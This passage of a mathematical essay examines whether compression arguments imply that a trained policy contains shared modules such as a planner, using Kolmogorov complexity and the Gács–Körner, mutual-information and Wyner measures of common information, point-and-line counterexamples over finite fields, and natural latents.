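The inequality guarantees nothing when the solutions are simple on their own. If the ten solutions had 300 bits each, it would show only that the 4,000-bit policy saves at least −1,000 bits. Tic-tac-toe is a small example. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce a search algorithm.

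Much harder games are also simple in this sense, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Böck's table for Connect Four is enormous, but a program of probably a few thousand bits could compute every value in it from the rules of the game by exhaustive search. A huge table is therefore not evidence of a large K(sᵢ). When Hubinger and colleagues say that some tasks need a very complex policy, they must mean the size of the policy written out in full, because a policy that a short search program can generate has low Kolmogorov complexity.

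Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, runs into the same difficulty with a controller and the world it controls, which the paper treats as two interacting programs, R and W. If the world's output is simple, W and R probably have a short joint description. But that could be because each is simple by itself, in which case they need not share anything. Ruffini therefore compares the output with the regulator on and off. If switching it off makes the output Δ bits more complex, the world cannot be too simple, since it can produce the more complex output alone. Ruffini then gives shorter programs a higher prior probability and proves that, for some constant C,

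P(W, R | output) ≤ C · 2^I(W:R) · 2^(−Δ)

This bound on the pair's probability halves for each bit by which the mutual information of W and R falls short of Δ. The comparison with the regulator off gives a lower bound on the complexity of the world. The total-saving inequality needs a similar lower bound for every solution.

### Planners too short to show up

Even when the policy contains a shared planner, the planner may contribute very little to the total saving. Suppose the planner takes 300 bits, the rules of each of ten unrelated games take 700, and no shorter programs exist. Each solution then has a complexity of 1,000 bits, and all ten together have a complexity of 300 + 10 × 700 = 7,300 bits. The total saving is 2,700 bits, the length of nine copies of the planner.

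For two games the saving is only 300 bits, and an error term can be larger than that. In Zimand's version of the symmetry of mutual information, the error for strings of length n is 5 log n. A table that covers sixty one-bit observations has about 2⁶¹ entries, so this error is about 305 bits. Error terms that depend on the complexity of the strings instead of their length are much smaller, here a few dozen bits plus a constant.

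That constant depends on the programming language, and it matters more. In a language with tree search as a built-in command, each of the ten separate programs is about 300 bits shorter, and so is the joint program. The separate complexities then add up to 7,000 bits, the same as the joint complexity, so there is no saving. With n games, sharing the planner saves 300(n − 1) bits in the language without built-in tree search and about zero in the language with it, however large n is.

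Within one language the saving is a definite number, but the theory gives no reason to prefer a language in which the planner has to be written out over one that has it built in. A million bits of shared facts would be easier to detect than a planner, because no ordinary programming language has those facts built in. The compression argument relies on a planner being short compared with the behaviour it generates, which is awkward because a shorter planner adds less to the total saving.

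### Measuring the saving with a compressor

Applying the inequality to real solutions requires a lower bound on each K(sᵢ), but compressors give only upper bounds. Suppose an ordinary compressor cannot shorten any of ten 1,000-bit solutions, and a 1,500-bit policy prints them all. The estimated saving is 8,500 bits. But the policy might be ten unrelated 150-bit programs placed side by side, each generating a string whose pattern the compressor cannot detect. Each solution would then have a complexity of about 150 bits, and the true saving would be about zero.

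A compressor can also underestimate how much information strings share. Lempel–Ziv compressors such as gzip mainly replace repeated stretches of a file with references to earlier ones. Random 1,000-bit strings a and b and their bitwise sum contain no long repeats, so such a compressor would need about 3,000 bits for all three and would miss the 1,000 bits that could be saved by computing the sum from a and b.

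Ruffini recommends using the same compressor throughout a comparison and lists some alternatives to Lempel–Ziv. One splits a string into small blocks and looks up the complexity of each in a table made by running very many small machines. It detects some small-scale patterns that Lempel–Ziv misses, but the result depends on the table and on where the blocks begin. Trained neural networks can also serve as compressors. A better compressor tightens the upper bounds but still gives no lower bound.

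Grünwald and Vitányi observe that many compressors come close to K for most strings in the set of interest. This helps little with task solutions, because a string that a short policy can generate may be one of the exceptions.

In an artificial experiment, random strings can supply the missing lower bound with high probability, though without proof. Each of the ten bitwise sums is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that its complexity is more than 10 bits below its length is less than one in a thousand. The ten complexities therefore add up to at least 9,900 bits with a probability above 99%, in which case a 4,000-bit policy guarantees a saving of about 5,900 bits. This method does not carry over to natural tasks such as chess, where the correct moves are not drawn at random.

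### From shared information to a shared part

When the solutions share information, the sum K(s₁) + … + K(sₙ) exceeds K(s₁, …, sₙ), regardless of which program prints the solutions. A shared part, however, is a module that a particular program uses for several solutions.

Two further conditions must hold for the shared information to correspond to a distinct part of the program. First, some string z must be computable from each solution separately with little extra information, so that every K(z|sᵢ) is small. Second, the program must keep z in one place, behind an interface, even if marking it off takes extra bits. The inequality establishes neither condition. *Information Distance* (2010) notes that two strings can have a great deal of mutual information but very little common information of the kind z would hold.

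Ruffini's result has the same limit. Ruffini counts a regulator as containing a model of the world whenever the regulator's program and the world's program have positive mutual information. A plain on/off thermostat qualifies because its rule reflects that heating warms the room. Ruffini states explicitly that the theorems do not show that the regulator contains a modular planner.

A program can also have a shared part when the solutions that use it share no information. One of the shortest programs for a, b and a ⊕ b stores a and b and computes a ⊕ b from them. Deleting a spoils the tasks with solutions a and a ⊕ b but not the task with solution b, even though a and a ⊕ b are independent. Another program of the same length prints the same solutions without storing a. It stores b and a ⊕ b and computes a from them.

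## Three measures of what two solutions share

"What two task solutions share" can mean a part that can be computed from either solution alone, the number of bits saved by describing them together, or a part that accounts for all of their overlap. Information theory has a measure for each, and their values usually differ. They are easiest to compute in Shannon's setting, where X and Y are random variables. For example, X can be the right answer to a yes-or-no decision in one task and Y the right answer to the matching decision in another. Two whole solutions are then many independent draws of the pair.

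### The definitions

Péter Gács and János Körner defined the readable part in 1973. Suppose one person sees only X, another sees only Y, and each applies a fixed function to what they see. If the two results always match, the result is common to X and Y in the strictest sense. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most informative result of this kind, which is called the common part:

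C_GK(X;Y) = max H(f(X)), over functions f and g with f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), is the number of bits saved by a joint description.

In 1975 Aaron Wyner took a different approach and looked for a mediator, a variable W that leaves X and Y independent once one knows it. There is always at least one, because X itself qualifies. Wyner's common information is the cost of the cheapest:

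C_W(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W), over all W given which X and Y are independent

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two microphones recording one speaker. For someone who knows the voice signal, one recording carries no further information about the other, so the voice is a mediator. It is not a common part, because each recording also contains its own noise and neither determines the voice exactly.

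The three measures always come in the same order:

C_GK(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C_W(X;Y)

X and Y both determine the common part, so each gives at least as much information about the other as the common part contains. A mediator must carry at least I(X;Y) bits because all the information Y gives about X passes through it.

Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974, objected to Wyner's choice of name because they thought nothing called common information should exceed the mutual information. They preferred "indecomposable entropy". They also thought it meaningless to ask for the one right notion, since each measure answers a different coding problem. The same is true of policies, where a common part is something that both solutions contain, while a mediator is something from which a program could build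 them.

### Connected components

Karakasis and Saad describe two perception systems that label the objects passing through a road intersection. One system calls every light vehicle a car, while the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The most detailed description that both systems can always work out from their own labels is "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" or "person".

We can see why from a graph with the possible values of X on the left, those of Y on the right, and an edge between any two values that can occur together. "Car" has edges to both "sedan" and "SUV", so the function applied to Y must give the same result for "sedan" and "SUV", because both results have to match the one for "car". By the same reasoning, the result is the same along any path of edges, so it is constant on each connected component. Conversely, the value of X alone determines the component, and so does the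 value of Y. The common part is therefore the component's label, and C_GK is the entropy of that label.

Now suppose that once in a million objects the first system calls an SUV a truck. This adds an edge that joins the light vehicles to the heavy ones, so both systems can now work out with certainty only whether the object is a vehicle or a person. Ahlswede and Körner note that the common part depends only on which pairs have probability zero. Slight noise can therefore destroy it by giving an impossible pair a small positive probability, which connects two components just as a large one would.

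Wyner's measure changes continuously with the probabilities (*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, 2014), while the Gács–Körner measure jumps. The mutual information can also exceed the common part by any amount. For example, two correlated Gaussian variables have no common part unless the correlation is perfect, yet their mutual information grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

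### Noisy copies of a bit

Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of it, except that with probability q a fresh random bit replaces the copy. Half of the fresh bits happen to match X, so Y differs from X with probability p = q/2. The mutual information is 1 − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Wyner worked out the cost of the best mediator, which Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, give as

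C_W = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a), where a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2

In the last row of the table, noise flips the copy with probability p = 0.1. All values are in bits.

| Y is a copy of X | Common part | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| without noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| replaced with probability 0.01 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| replaced with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| flipped with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

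Without noise, the graph consists of two separate edges, one between the zeros and one between the ones. Any noise adds the two missing edges and leaves a single component. Replacing one copy in a hundred therefore removes the whole common part but less than 5% of the mutual information. Banerjee (2014), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, makes the same point about larger graphs, which can be connected even though deleting a few edges with very little total probability would split them into many substantial components.

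For the flipped bit, the best mediator is a hidden fair bit W. X and Y are both noisy copies of W, each flipped independently with probability a, which is about 0.053. They differ when exactly one of them has flipped, which happens with probability 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, as required. X and Y together do not always determine W, because when they differ, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Karakasis and Saad also consider mediators that can be computed from X and Y. For the flipped bit, the smallest of these is X or Y itself, which has 1 bit. So if two solutions are related in this way, the smallest part that can be computed from them and accounts for all of their overlap is one of the solutions in full.

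### A shared message and two private ones

Both common-information measures also apply to a communication problem that resembles the question about modules. In *Common information revisited*, Razenshteyn (2011) describes a sender who has to deliver one string to each of two receivers. The sender transmits a message c to both receivers and private messages a and b to one each. In a program, c would correspond to a shared module, and a and b to the code specific to each task.

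Take 1,000 draws of the flipped bit. Each string needs 1,000 bits on its own, and the two together need 1,469. Ignoring lower-order terms, these are some ways to divide up the description:

| Shared message | Private messages | Total | Bits each receiver gets | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | yes |
| 531 | 469 and 469 | 1,469 | 1,000 and 1,000 | no |
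| 873 | 298 and 298 | 1,469 | 1,171 and 1,171 | yes |
| 1,000 (all of X) | 0 and 469 | 1,469 | 1,000 and 1,469 | yes |

The ideal division would have a 531-bit shared message containing exactly the mutual information, and neither receiver would get more than it needs. Yu and Tan show that if no receiver may get more than it needs, the shared message can be no longer than the common part, which here is empty. If instead the total must be as short as possible, the shared message must be at least as long as Wyner's measure. Each receiver then gets 171 bits that are only about the other string.

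Encoding the two solutions together can save the full 531 bits, but not by sharing a 531-bit module. A program of minimal length could have a shared module for these solutions, but the module would have to include material that only one of them uses.

Razenshteyn proved a lower bound on this overhead. When noise flips each bit with probability p, the two receivers together get at least 2p bits more than they need for every bit of the shared message. At p = 0.1 that is 0.2 bits. In the example where a random bit replaces the copied bit once in a hundred draws, p is 0.005 and the minimum is 0.01 bits. With the best mediator for that example, the shared message is 995 bits and each private message is about 25, so each receiver gets about 1,020 bits for a 1,000-bit string. The exact common part is gone, but a shared module would still add very little overhead. Approximate versions of the common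 part, such as natural latents, make use of this low overhead.

### When the three measures agree

All three measures are equal when one can write X as (X′, V) and Y as (Y′, V), with X′ and Y′ independent given V. V is then both a common part and a mediator. In the graph, X and Y are independent within each component. The earlier strings ab and bc follow the same pattern, with b as V.

In every other case both inequalities are strict, according to Karakasis and Saad. Ahlswede and Körner had already proved that if Wyner's measure equals the mutual information, the common part does too. The common part can also be positive but smaller than the mutual information. For example, if X and Y consist of one perfectly copied bit and one bit that noise flips with probability 0.1, the common part is 1 bit, the mutual information is 1.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 1.873 bits. The common part is the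 copied bit, which leaves 0.531 bits of the mutual information unexplained.

### More than two tasks

Both definitions extend to any number of variables. A common part must be readable from each one, and a mediator must make them all independent of each other. Adding a variable can therefore never enlarge the common part or reduce Wyner's measure.

One of Karakasis and Saad's examples shows how much the common part and Wyner's measure can differ. Let u, v and t be unrelated random strings, each 1,000 bits long. One task's solution contains u and v, another's contains v and t, and a third's contains t and u. Every pair of solutions has a common part of 1,000 bits, but all three together have none. Wyner's measure for the three is 3,000 bits, which is also the total saving. A program could store each string once and use it for two tasks, which would be a thoroughly modular design. An empty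 common part across all tasks is therefore no evidence against reusable modules, because each module may serve only some of the tasks.

All three measures are zero for every pair of the strings a, b and a ⊕ b. For the three together, the common part is still empty, but a mediator needs 2,000 bits, twice the total saving. The three bits in each position always contain an even number of ones, so they can be independent given the mediator only if it fixes all of them. The mediator therefore has to determine all three strings completely.

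### Long sequences of draws

Two people who each see only one noisy bit cannot be certain of agreeing on anything, and Gács and Körner proved that giving them more draws doesn't help. Let Xⁿ and Yⁿ be n independent draws of X and Y. The two people apply functions fₙ and gₙ to their whole sequences, and the outputs may differ with probability at most ε. The highest achievable rate of agreed information, H(fₙ(Xⁿ))/n, tends to C_GK(X;Y) as n goes to infinity and ε then goes to zero.

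If the graph is connected, the rate is zero. According to Makarychev and Makarychev (2012), in *Chain Independence and Common Information*, nothing can be extracted unless the table of joint probabilities is a block matrix, meaning that its rows and columns can be reordered so that the nonzero entries fall into separate blocks. These blocks are the graph's connected components. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, adds that the rate reaches the mutual information only if X and Y are independent within each block.

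In the flipped-bit example, if both people report their first bit, they agree 90% of the time. If they report their first ten bits, they agree on all ten only 35% of the time. If each reports the majority of three bits, they agree 86.4% of the time, less often than with a single bit. Averaging would remove noise if the three bits were repeated measurements of one quantity, but each draw is a new bit.

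Yu and Tan's proof relies on a version of maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. For the flipped bit it is 0.8, no matter how many draws the functions use. Two functions that always agree and are not constant would need a correlation of 1. So when the graph is connected, two functions that almost always agree must be almost constant.

The theorem gives only the limiting rate per draw as sequences grow, not the number of bits two people can agree on at a particular length and error tolerance. It also assumes independent draws from a single distribution, but the decisions in a real policy depend on one another, and a task solution is one fixed string with no distribution attached. A separate proof is therefore needed to show that individual strings have no common part.

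## Solutions that share information but have no common part

In *On common information*, Muchnik (1998) credits his father, A. A. Muchnik, with asking whether the information that two strings share can always be extracted as a string of its own. For strings x and y, this would be a string z whose complexity equals I(x:y) and which provides that many bits of information about each of x and y. For ab and bc, b is such a string. In general such a string need not exist, and a simple counterexample is a point and a line that passes through it.

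### A random point on a random line

The plane in this example has finitely many points because its coordinates come from a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by the usual rules. The numbers 0 to 4 form a field if one keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2 and 2 × 4 = 3. Each coordinate has five possible values, so the plane has 25 points. The non-vertical line with slope a and intercept b consists of the points (c, ac + b), and there are 25 such lines. For example, the line with slope 2 and intercept 1 contains (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 0), (3, 2) and (4, 4). Each of these lines contains five points, so there are 125 incidences, or pairs of a point and a line through it.

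At most one line passes through two different points. A line through (1, 3) and (2, 0) has slope (0 − 3)/(2 − 1) = −3, which is 2 in this field, and the slope and either point determine the intercept. No line passes through two different points with the same first coordinate, because vertical lines are excluded.

In a field with 2^n elements, each element takes n bits to write. The geometry is the same as in arithmetic with remainders, although multiplication is defined differently. There are 2^(2n) points, 2^(2n) lines and 2^(3n) incidences. If x is the point and y the line of a randomly chosen incidence, then by the usual counting argument x and y almost certainly have complexities of about 2n each, and the pair has a complexity of about 3n. They therefore share about 2n + 2n − 3n = n bits. Someone who knows the line can find the point from its first coordinate, and someone who knows the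 point can find the line from its slope. Either way, this takes n bits instead of 2n.

These n bits are hard to locate. The slope is half of the line's description, but a point lies on one line of every slope, so the point gives no information about the slope. For almost every point, all intercepts are equally possible too, so the point gives no information about the intercept either. Likewise, the line gives no information about either of the point's coordinates on its own.

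Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues (2002), in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, proved that no cleverer choice works either. For a random incidence, every string z whose length is at most polynomial in n satisfies

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y) + O(log n)

Suppose n is a million and someone can compute z from the point with 1,000 extra bits, and from the line with another 1,000. Then z has a complexity of at most about 4,000 bits, although the point and the line share a million bits of information. When slight noise destroys an exact common part, an approximate one remains, but the point and the line do not have even an approximate one. If one person holds the point and another holds the line, they can still agree on a shared string by exchanging messages.

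### Why there is no common part

Over the five-element field, the point and the line share log 5 bits, or about 2.3. If a common part contained all of this information, it would have five equally likely values, and a point would always have the same value as every line through it. In the simplest case, this would sort the plane into five groups, each with five points, five lines and 25 of the 125 incidences. Every point in a group would then lie on every line in it, which is impossible because two points have at most one line in common.

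Five points and five lines have at most 12 incidences, less than half of the 25 that the common part would need. A line through d of the five points contains d(d − 1)/2 pairs of them. No pair lies on two lines, so the five lines together contain at most the ten pairs that five points form. Twelve incidences fit within this limit, since two lines with three points each and three lines with two points each contain nine pairs, but 13 incidences would require at least 11 pairs.

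The same count works for any k points and l lines. Let dᵢ be the number of the k points on the i-th line, and let E be the number of incidences, which is the sum of the dᵢ. Since no pair of points lies on two lines, the sum of dᵢ(dᵢ − 1) is at most k(k − 1). Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, combines this count with Cauchy's inequality, by which E² is at most l times the sum of the dᵢ². Together they give E² ≤ l(k² + E), and therefore

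E ≤ k√l + l

A million points and a million lines could conceivably have 10¹² incidences, but this bound allows only about 10⁹.

Restating this bound in terms of Kolmogorov complexity gives the theorem of Chernov and colleagues. Here m is K(z), p is K(z|x) and q is K(z|y), and we ignore terms of order log n.

1. By the chain rule, K(x|z) = K(x) + K(z|x) − K(z) = 2n + p − m. In the same way, K(y|z) = 2n + q − m.
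2. Collect all points whose complexity given z is at most 2n + p − m. Each has a program of at most that length, so there are at most about k = 2^(2n + p − m) of them, and x is one. Similarly, there are at most about l = 2^(2n + q − m) lines whose complexity given z is at most 2n + q − m, and y is one of those.
3. A computer that has z can list these points and lines by running all sufficiently short programs in parallel, and it can list the E incidences between them as they appear. To specify x and y together, it is enough to give z and the position of their incidence in the list. Hence 3n ≤ m + log E.
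4. Suppose k√l is the larger term in the bound on E. Then 3n ≤ m + (2n + p − m) + (2n + q − m)/2, which simplifies to m ≤ 2p + q.
5. Suppose instead that l is larger. Then 3n ≤ m + (2n + q − m), so q ≥ n. Since one can describe z by describing x first, m ≤ 2n + p ≤ p + 2q.

In both cases m is at most 2p + 2q, as claimed. The proof uses only one geometric fact, that two points have at most one line in common.

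*Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography* (Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov, 2024) shows that both factors of 2 can be dropped for strings z of complexity at most n. The resulting inequality, K(z) ≤ K(z|x) + K(z|y), is the same as for unrelated x and y. For strings that share information, the general inequality has an additional term I(x:y) on the right, because a common part can contain up to that many bits. The point and the line therefore have no more of a common part, among strings of up to n bits, than two unrelated strings do.

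### A policy for two tasks

To turn the example into a policy, let n be 1,000 and suppose that each of two tasks consists of 2,000 yes-or-no decisions. The correct answers are the bits of the point's two coordinates in task A and the bits of the line's slope and intercept in task B. A program can store the slope a, the intercept b, the first coordinate c and a short routine for arithmetic in the field. It prints c and then ac + b in task A, and a and then b in task B.

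Apart from the routine and some bookkeeping, this program takes 3,000 bits, whereas two separate programs would take 4,000. It is about as short as any program for both tasks can be, because it uses the 1,000 bits that the solutions share. Yet the solutions have no reusable piece of about 1,000 bits in common, contrary to what one would expect from the compression argument. Computing any 1,000-bit string from each solution separately takes at least 1,000 extra bits in total. For example, the slope takes no extra bits to read off from the solution to task B, but the full 1,000 bits to compute from the solution to task A.

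The solutions rs and rt, where r, s and t are unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits, have the same complexities, but their common part, r, accounts for everything they share, as b does for ab and bc. Knowing how far two solutions can be compressed, separately and together, is therefore not enough to determine whether they have such a common part.

### A module that only the joint program contains

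One could reply that a module must exist somewhere in the program but need not be recoverable from the program's behaviour on each task. A chess engine has a separate search routine even if its moves do not reveal the code. Similarly, the joint program for the point and the line might contain a shared part that helps produce both solutions.

Suppose the program consists of a shared part w and private code for each task. The private code must supply whatever w leaves open, so the total length is at least K(w) + K(x|w) + K(y|w). By the chain rule, this equals

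K(x,y,w) + I(x:y|w)

apart from logarithmic terms. The first term is at least 3n, because it includes both solutions. The second is the information that x and y still share when one knows w, and the program has to store it twice, once in each piece of private code. A program of this form can therefore be as short as possible only if w is a mediator, which leaves x and y with nothing further in common.

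Caillat-Grenier and colleagues proved that every mediator for a typical point and line determines one of them up to O(log n) bits. Their proof uses the same count of incidences. Suppose that, given w, k points are no more complex than x and l lines are no more complex than y. If these points and lines had far fewer than kl incidences, one could specify x and y jointly, by their position in the list of incidences, in fewer bits than separately. The two would then still share information given w, so w would not be a mediator. The number of incidences must therefore be within a factor polynomial in n of kl. But it is at most k√l + l, so k or l must itself be at most polynomial in n. O(log n) bits are then enough to pick out x or y from the smaller of the two sets.

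The cheapest mediator therefore has 2n bits, twice as many as the solutions share. With n = 1,000 and the error terms ignored, the two pairs compare as follows:

| Solutions | Complexity of each | Joint complexity | Shared information | Largest common part | Cheapest mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs and rt | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| a point and a line through it | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

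The only clean way to divide the shortest program is therefore to store one solution whole and add the information needed to produce the other. The program above stores the line. Its shared part is the pair a and b, which is the entire solution to task B, and task A adds the 1,000 bits of c. An equally short program stores the point and adds the slope to get the line. Noisy copies of a bit are a less extreme case, because their best mediator contains neither solution.

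One could still call the program modular, since deleting a and b makes it fail at task B and get the second half of task A wrong, while deleting c harms only task A. But the compression argument predicts a general piece, such as a planner, that several solutions use and that is not itself the answer to any one task. In this example the shared part is one task's complete answer, and the programmer chooses arbitrarily which task that is.

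The theorem applies to programs with one shared part and two pieces of private code, and only if their length is within a logarithmic term of the minimum. It leaves open whether a somewhat longer program could have a better shared part.

### Longer programs and the choice of field

Whether a longer program helps depends on the field. Some fields contain a smaller field, called a subfield, whose size is the square root of their own. For example, the field with 25 elements contains the field with five. The plane over the larger field has 25³ = 15,625 incidences, and Chernov and colleagues showed how to split these into 125 classes. Each class is a copy of the plane over the smaller field, with 25 points, 25 lines and 125 incidences. In general, a field with p² elements gives p³ classes, each with p² points and p² lines.

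The shared part can then be the number of the class. Since p is 2^(n/2), this number takes 1.5n bits, and given the class, the point and the line take n bits each. With n = 1,000, the program has 1,500 shared bits and two private pieces of 1,000 bits. Its total length is 3,500 bits, compared with 3,000 for the shortest joint program and 4,000 for two separate programs. Although it is 500 bits longer than the shortest joint program, it has a shared part that is shorter than either solution and does not determine either of them.

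Fields whose size is a prime number have no proper subfields. Romashchenko (2025) proved in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* that this division is impossible in these fields. The proof relies on a theorem by Sophie Stevens and Frank de Zeeuw about planes over prime fields. If M is not too large compared with the field, M points and M lines in such a plane have at most about M^(22/15) incidences, whereas the classes in the previous example reach M^(3/2). The exponents differ by only 1/30, but this is enough to rule out the division. Suppose that, as with the class number, 500 bits of each solution are still missing given both the shared part and the other solution. Then the overlap that remains given the shared part is at least 4n/7, or 571 bits, instead of 500, so the program takes at least 3,571 bits.

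One can choose a prime close to 2^n, so the point, the line and the pair have nearly the same complexities in both kinds of field. How well a shared part can work therefore depends on how the possible solutions to the two tasks are related, and cannot be determined from these complexities, even approximately. According to Romashchenko, the best trade-off between the size of z and the extra information needed to compute it from the point and from the line is still not fully understood, even for this example.

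### Many shared pieces but no largest one

Two solutions can also lack a common part for a much less serious reason. Chernov and colleagues construct a pair of strings from random blocks. Suppose there are 100 pairs of 100-bit blocks, and 100 coin tosses select one block from each pair. Let x contain all 200 blocks and y only the 100 selected ones, in order. In a policy, each pair of blocks might be two versions of a subroutine. The solution to task A would contain both versions of all 100 subroutines, and the solution to task B would contain one version of each.

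Here x has 20,000 bits and y has 10,000. Someone who knows x needs only the 100 coin tosses to find y, so the two strings share 9,900 bits. Every selected block is a common part, because its position is enough to extract it from either string, and giving the position takes about eight bits for x and seven for y. It seems natural to combine all these blocks into one largest common part, a string z that a short program can compute from either x or y, and from which a short program can compute any other common part.

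Chernov and colleagues proved that no such z exists if a "short" program is one of O(log n) bits, where n is the number of pairs and also the length of a block. Such a z would let a short program compute any selected block from it. No short program could compute a rejected block from z, because a short program computes z from y, and y gives no information about the blocks that it omits. Someone with x could then use a short program to compute z and check which of the blocks in x can be computed from z by short programs. This would reveal the results of all n coin tosses using only O(log n) bits, which is impossible because the tosses are random.

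The obstacle in this case comes mostly from the strict limit on extra bits. If the limit is raised slightly, y is a common part, because computing it from x takes only 100 extra bits, or 1% of y's length. A program for both tasks can also be fully modular, storing every block separately and reusing the selected ones. The absence of a largest common part is therefore weak evidence against modules unless it persists when many extra bits are allowed, as it does with the point and the line.

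### How unusual these pairs are

Muchnik proved that every sufficiently complex string has a partner with which it shares information but has no common part, as with a point and a line over a finite field. If x has a complexity of 2,000 bits, there is a y of about the same complexity that shares about 1,000 bits with it, and any z that provides 1,000 bits of information about each must have at least about 1,500 bits. A sufficiently complex solution to one task therefore never guarantees a common part with the solution to a second, even if the two share information. The proof treats x as a point in a finite plane and chooses y from the lines through that point. It does not show that the tasks people care about ever produce such pairs.

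The overlap can also be much larger than half. Chernov and colleagues consider a random pair of orthogonal k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space over a finite field. Each subspace shares a fraction k/(m − k) of its information with the other. For 9-dimensional subspaces of a 19-dimensional space this is 90%, yet any string computable from each of them with few extra bits must be simple.

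Relations drawn at random, with no geometry, also give such examples. Suppose each of two tasks has 2^n possible solutions, and only 2^(1.5n) pairs of solutions, chosen at random, can occur together. A typical pair then has two solutions of n bits each that share n/2 bits. Razenshteyn proved that for almost every such relation, a typical pair is as far from having a common part as its complexities allow. If a program has a shared part and two private parts of equal length, then either it is as long as two separate programs, or each task uses at least 1.5n bits, which is enough to describe both solutions. The compromise that a subfield makes possible is not available. In this setting a common part is exceptional and requires some special regularity in the relation.

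Matveev and Romashchenko (2026), in *Beyond Mutual Information*, measure the difficulty of extracting shared information from two random variables. For a candidate W they add up the information that X and Y still share given W, the information that W has about X beyond what Y provides, and the information that it has about Y beyond what X provides. They call the smallest possible sum the entanglement of X and Y:

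ℰ(X,Y) = min [ I(X:Y|W) + I(X:W|Y) + I(Y:W|X) ], over all W

The entanglement is zero exactly when a common part accounts for all the shared information. It also has an upper limit, because some choices of W are always available. The sum is I(X:Y) if W is empty, H(X|Y) if W is X, and H(Y|X) if W is Y. For the point and the line, all three values are about n.

The theorem in *Beyond Mutual Information* concerns pairs in which all the combinations that can occur are equally likely. Such a pair can be drawn as a graph with an edge for each possible combination. In an expander graph, the edges are spread so evenly that any two large sets of vertices have about as many edges between them as expected from their sizes. Matveev and Romashchenko proved that if the graph is an expander with equally many vertices on both sides, the entanglement is within a logarithmic term of its upper limit. For such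 a pair, no W does appreciably better than an empty one or a copy of one entire solution. They had conjectured the underlying inequality in *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality* (2026), where they also show that the points and lines of a finite plane form such a graph.

They also proved that pairs with nearly the greatest possible entanglement exist for practically every combination of H(X), H(Y) and I(X:Y), up to an overall scale. The amount of information two solutions share cannot establish that they have a common part, unless one solution almost determines the other or they share almost nothing.

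All these pairs come from algebra, counting arguments or random draws. Solutions to tasks that people actually set come from elsewhere, and there are reasons to expect many of them to resemble rs and rt. Two board games may use the same grid and turn-taking rule, and two chemistry questions may depend on the same table of atomic weights. Such shared material is a common part if one can recover it from each solution. But a solution is only a list of actions, and the shared rules may be as hard to extract from it as the slope of a line from one of its points. Nobody has shown whether solutions to natural tasks usually have a common part that accounts for most of what they share.

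Testing this directly would be difficult even for small examples, because complexities are uncomputable. Replacing strings with random variables only partly helps. The exact common part of the variables is easy to compute but too sensitive to noise. Wyner's measure is more robust, but *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can compute it in general unless P = NP.

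## When a common part does exist

Suppose ten tasks all depend on one table, a random string t of 5,000 bits, and each solution sᵢ consists of t followed by 1,000 random bits rᵢ of its own. Each solution has a complexity of 6,000 bits, and all ten together have a complexity of 5,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 15,000 bits. Describing them together therefore saves 45,000 bits over describing them separately, all because the table is described once instead of ten times. The table can be read from any one solution, and given t, one solution provides no information about another.

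John Wentworth and David Lorell call a string with these two properties a natural latent. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, they define it for a list of strings x₁, …, xₙ by two conditions on a string Λ. Mediation requires that Λ, together with a private string for each xᵢ, is one of the shortest descriptions of the whole list. Redundancy requires that for every i, Λ and a private string are one of the shortest descriptions of xᵢ alone. In terms of complexities:

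K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + … + K(xₙ|Λ) ≈ K(x₁, …, xₙ)

K(Λ) + K(xᵢ|Λ) ≈ K(xᵢ) for every i

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. The whole list satisfies mediation, with private strings that only give each item's position, and the empty string satisfies redundancy. By the chain rule, redundancy means that K(Λ|xᵢ) is close to zero, so a natural latent is a common part that is also a mediator. The table t meets both conditions, since 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 and 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000. For a list of two strings, the conditions together imply that K(Λ) is about I(x:y), so the latent contains the information that the strings share and little else.

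### Why two natural latents must agree

The post's title refers to a customer in a foreign bar who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender points to a drawing of the same drink on the menu, so they have understood each other from a single example. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that look for the shortest descriptions of their data. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the customer and bartender agree on the category because each has found a natural latent over the drinks in it, and any two natural latents over the same data are nearly the same.

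Their theorem is slightly more general. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, a short program computes Λ′ from Λ. Two natural latents both satisfy both conditions, so short programs convert each into the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of which strings depend on which. For two strings it also follows from an inequality that Romashchenko and Zimand (2019), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, use for another purpose:

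K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ K(Λ′|x) + K(Λ′|y) + I(x:y|Λ) + O(log n)

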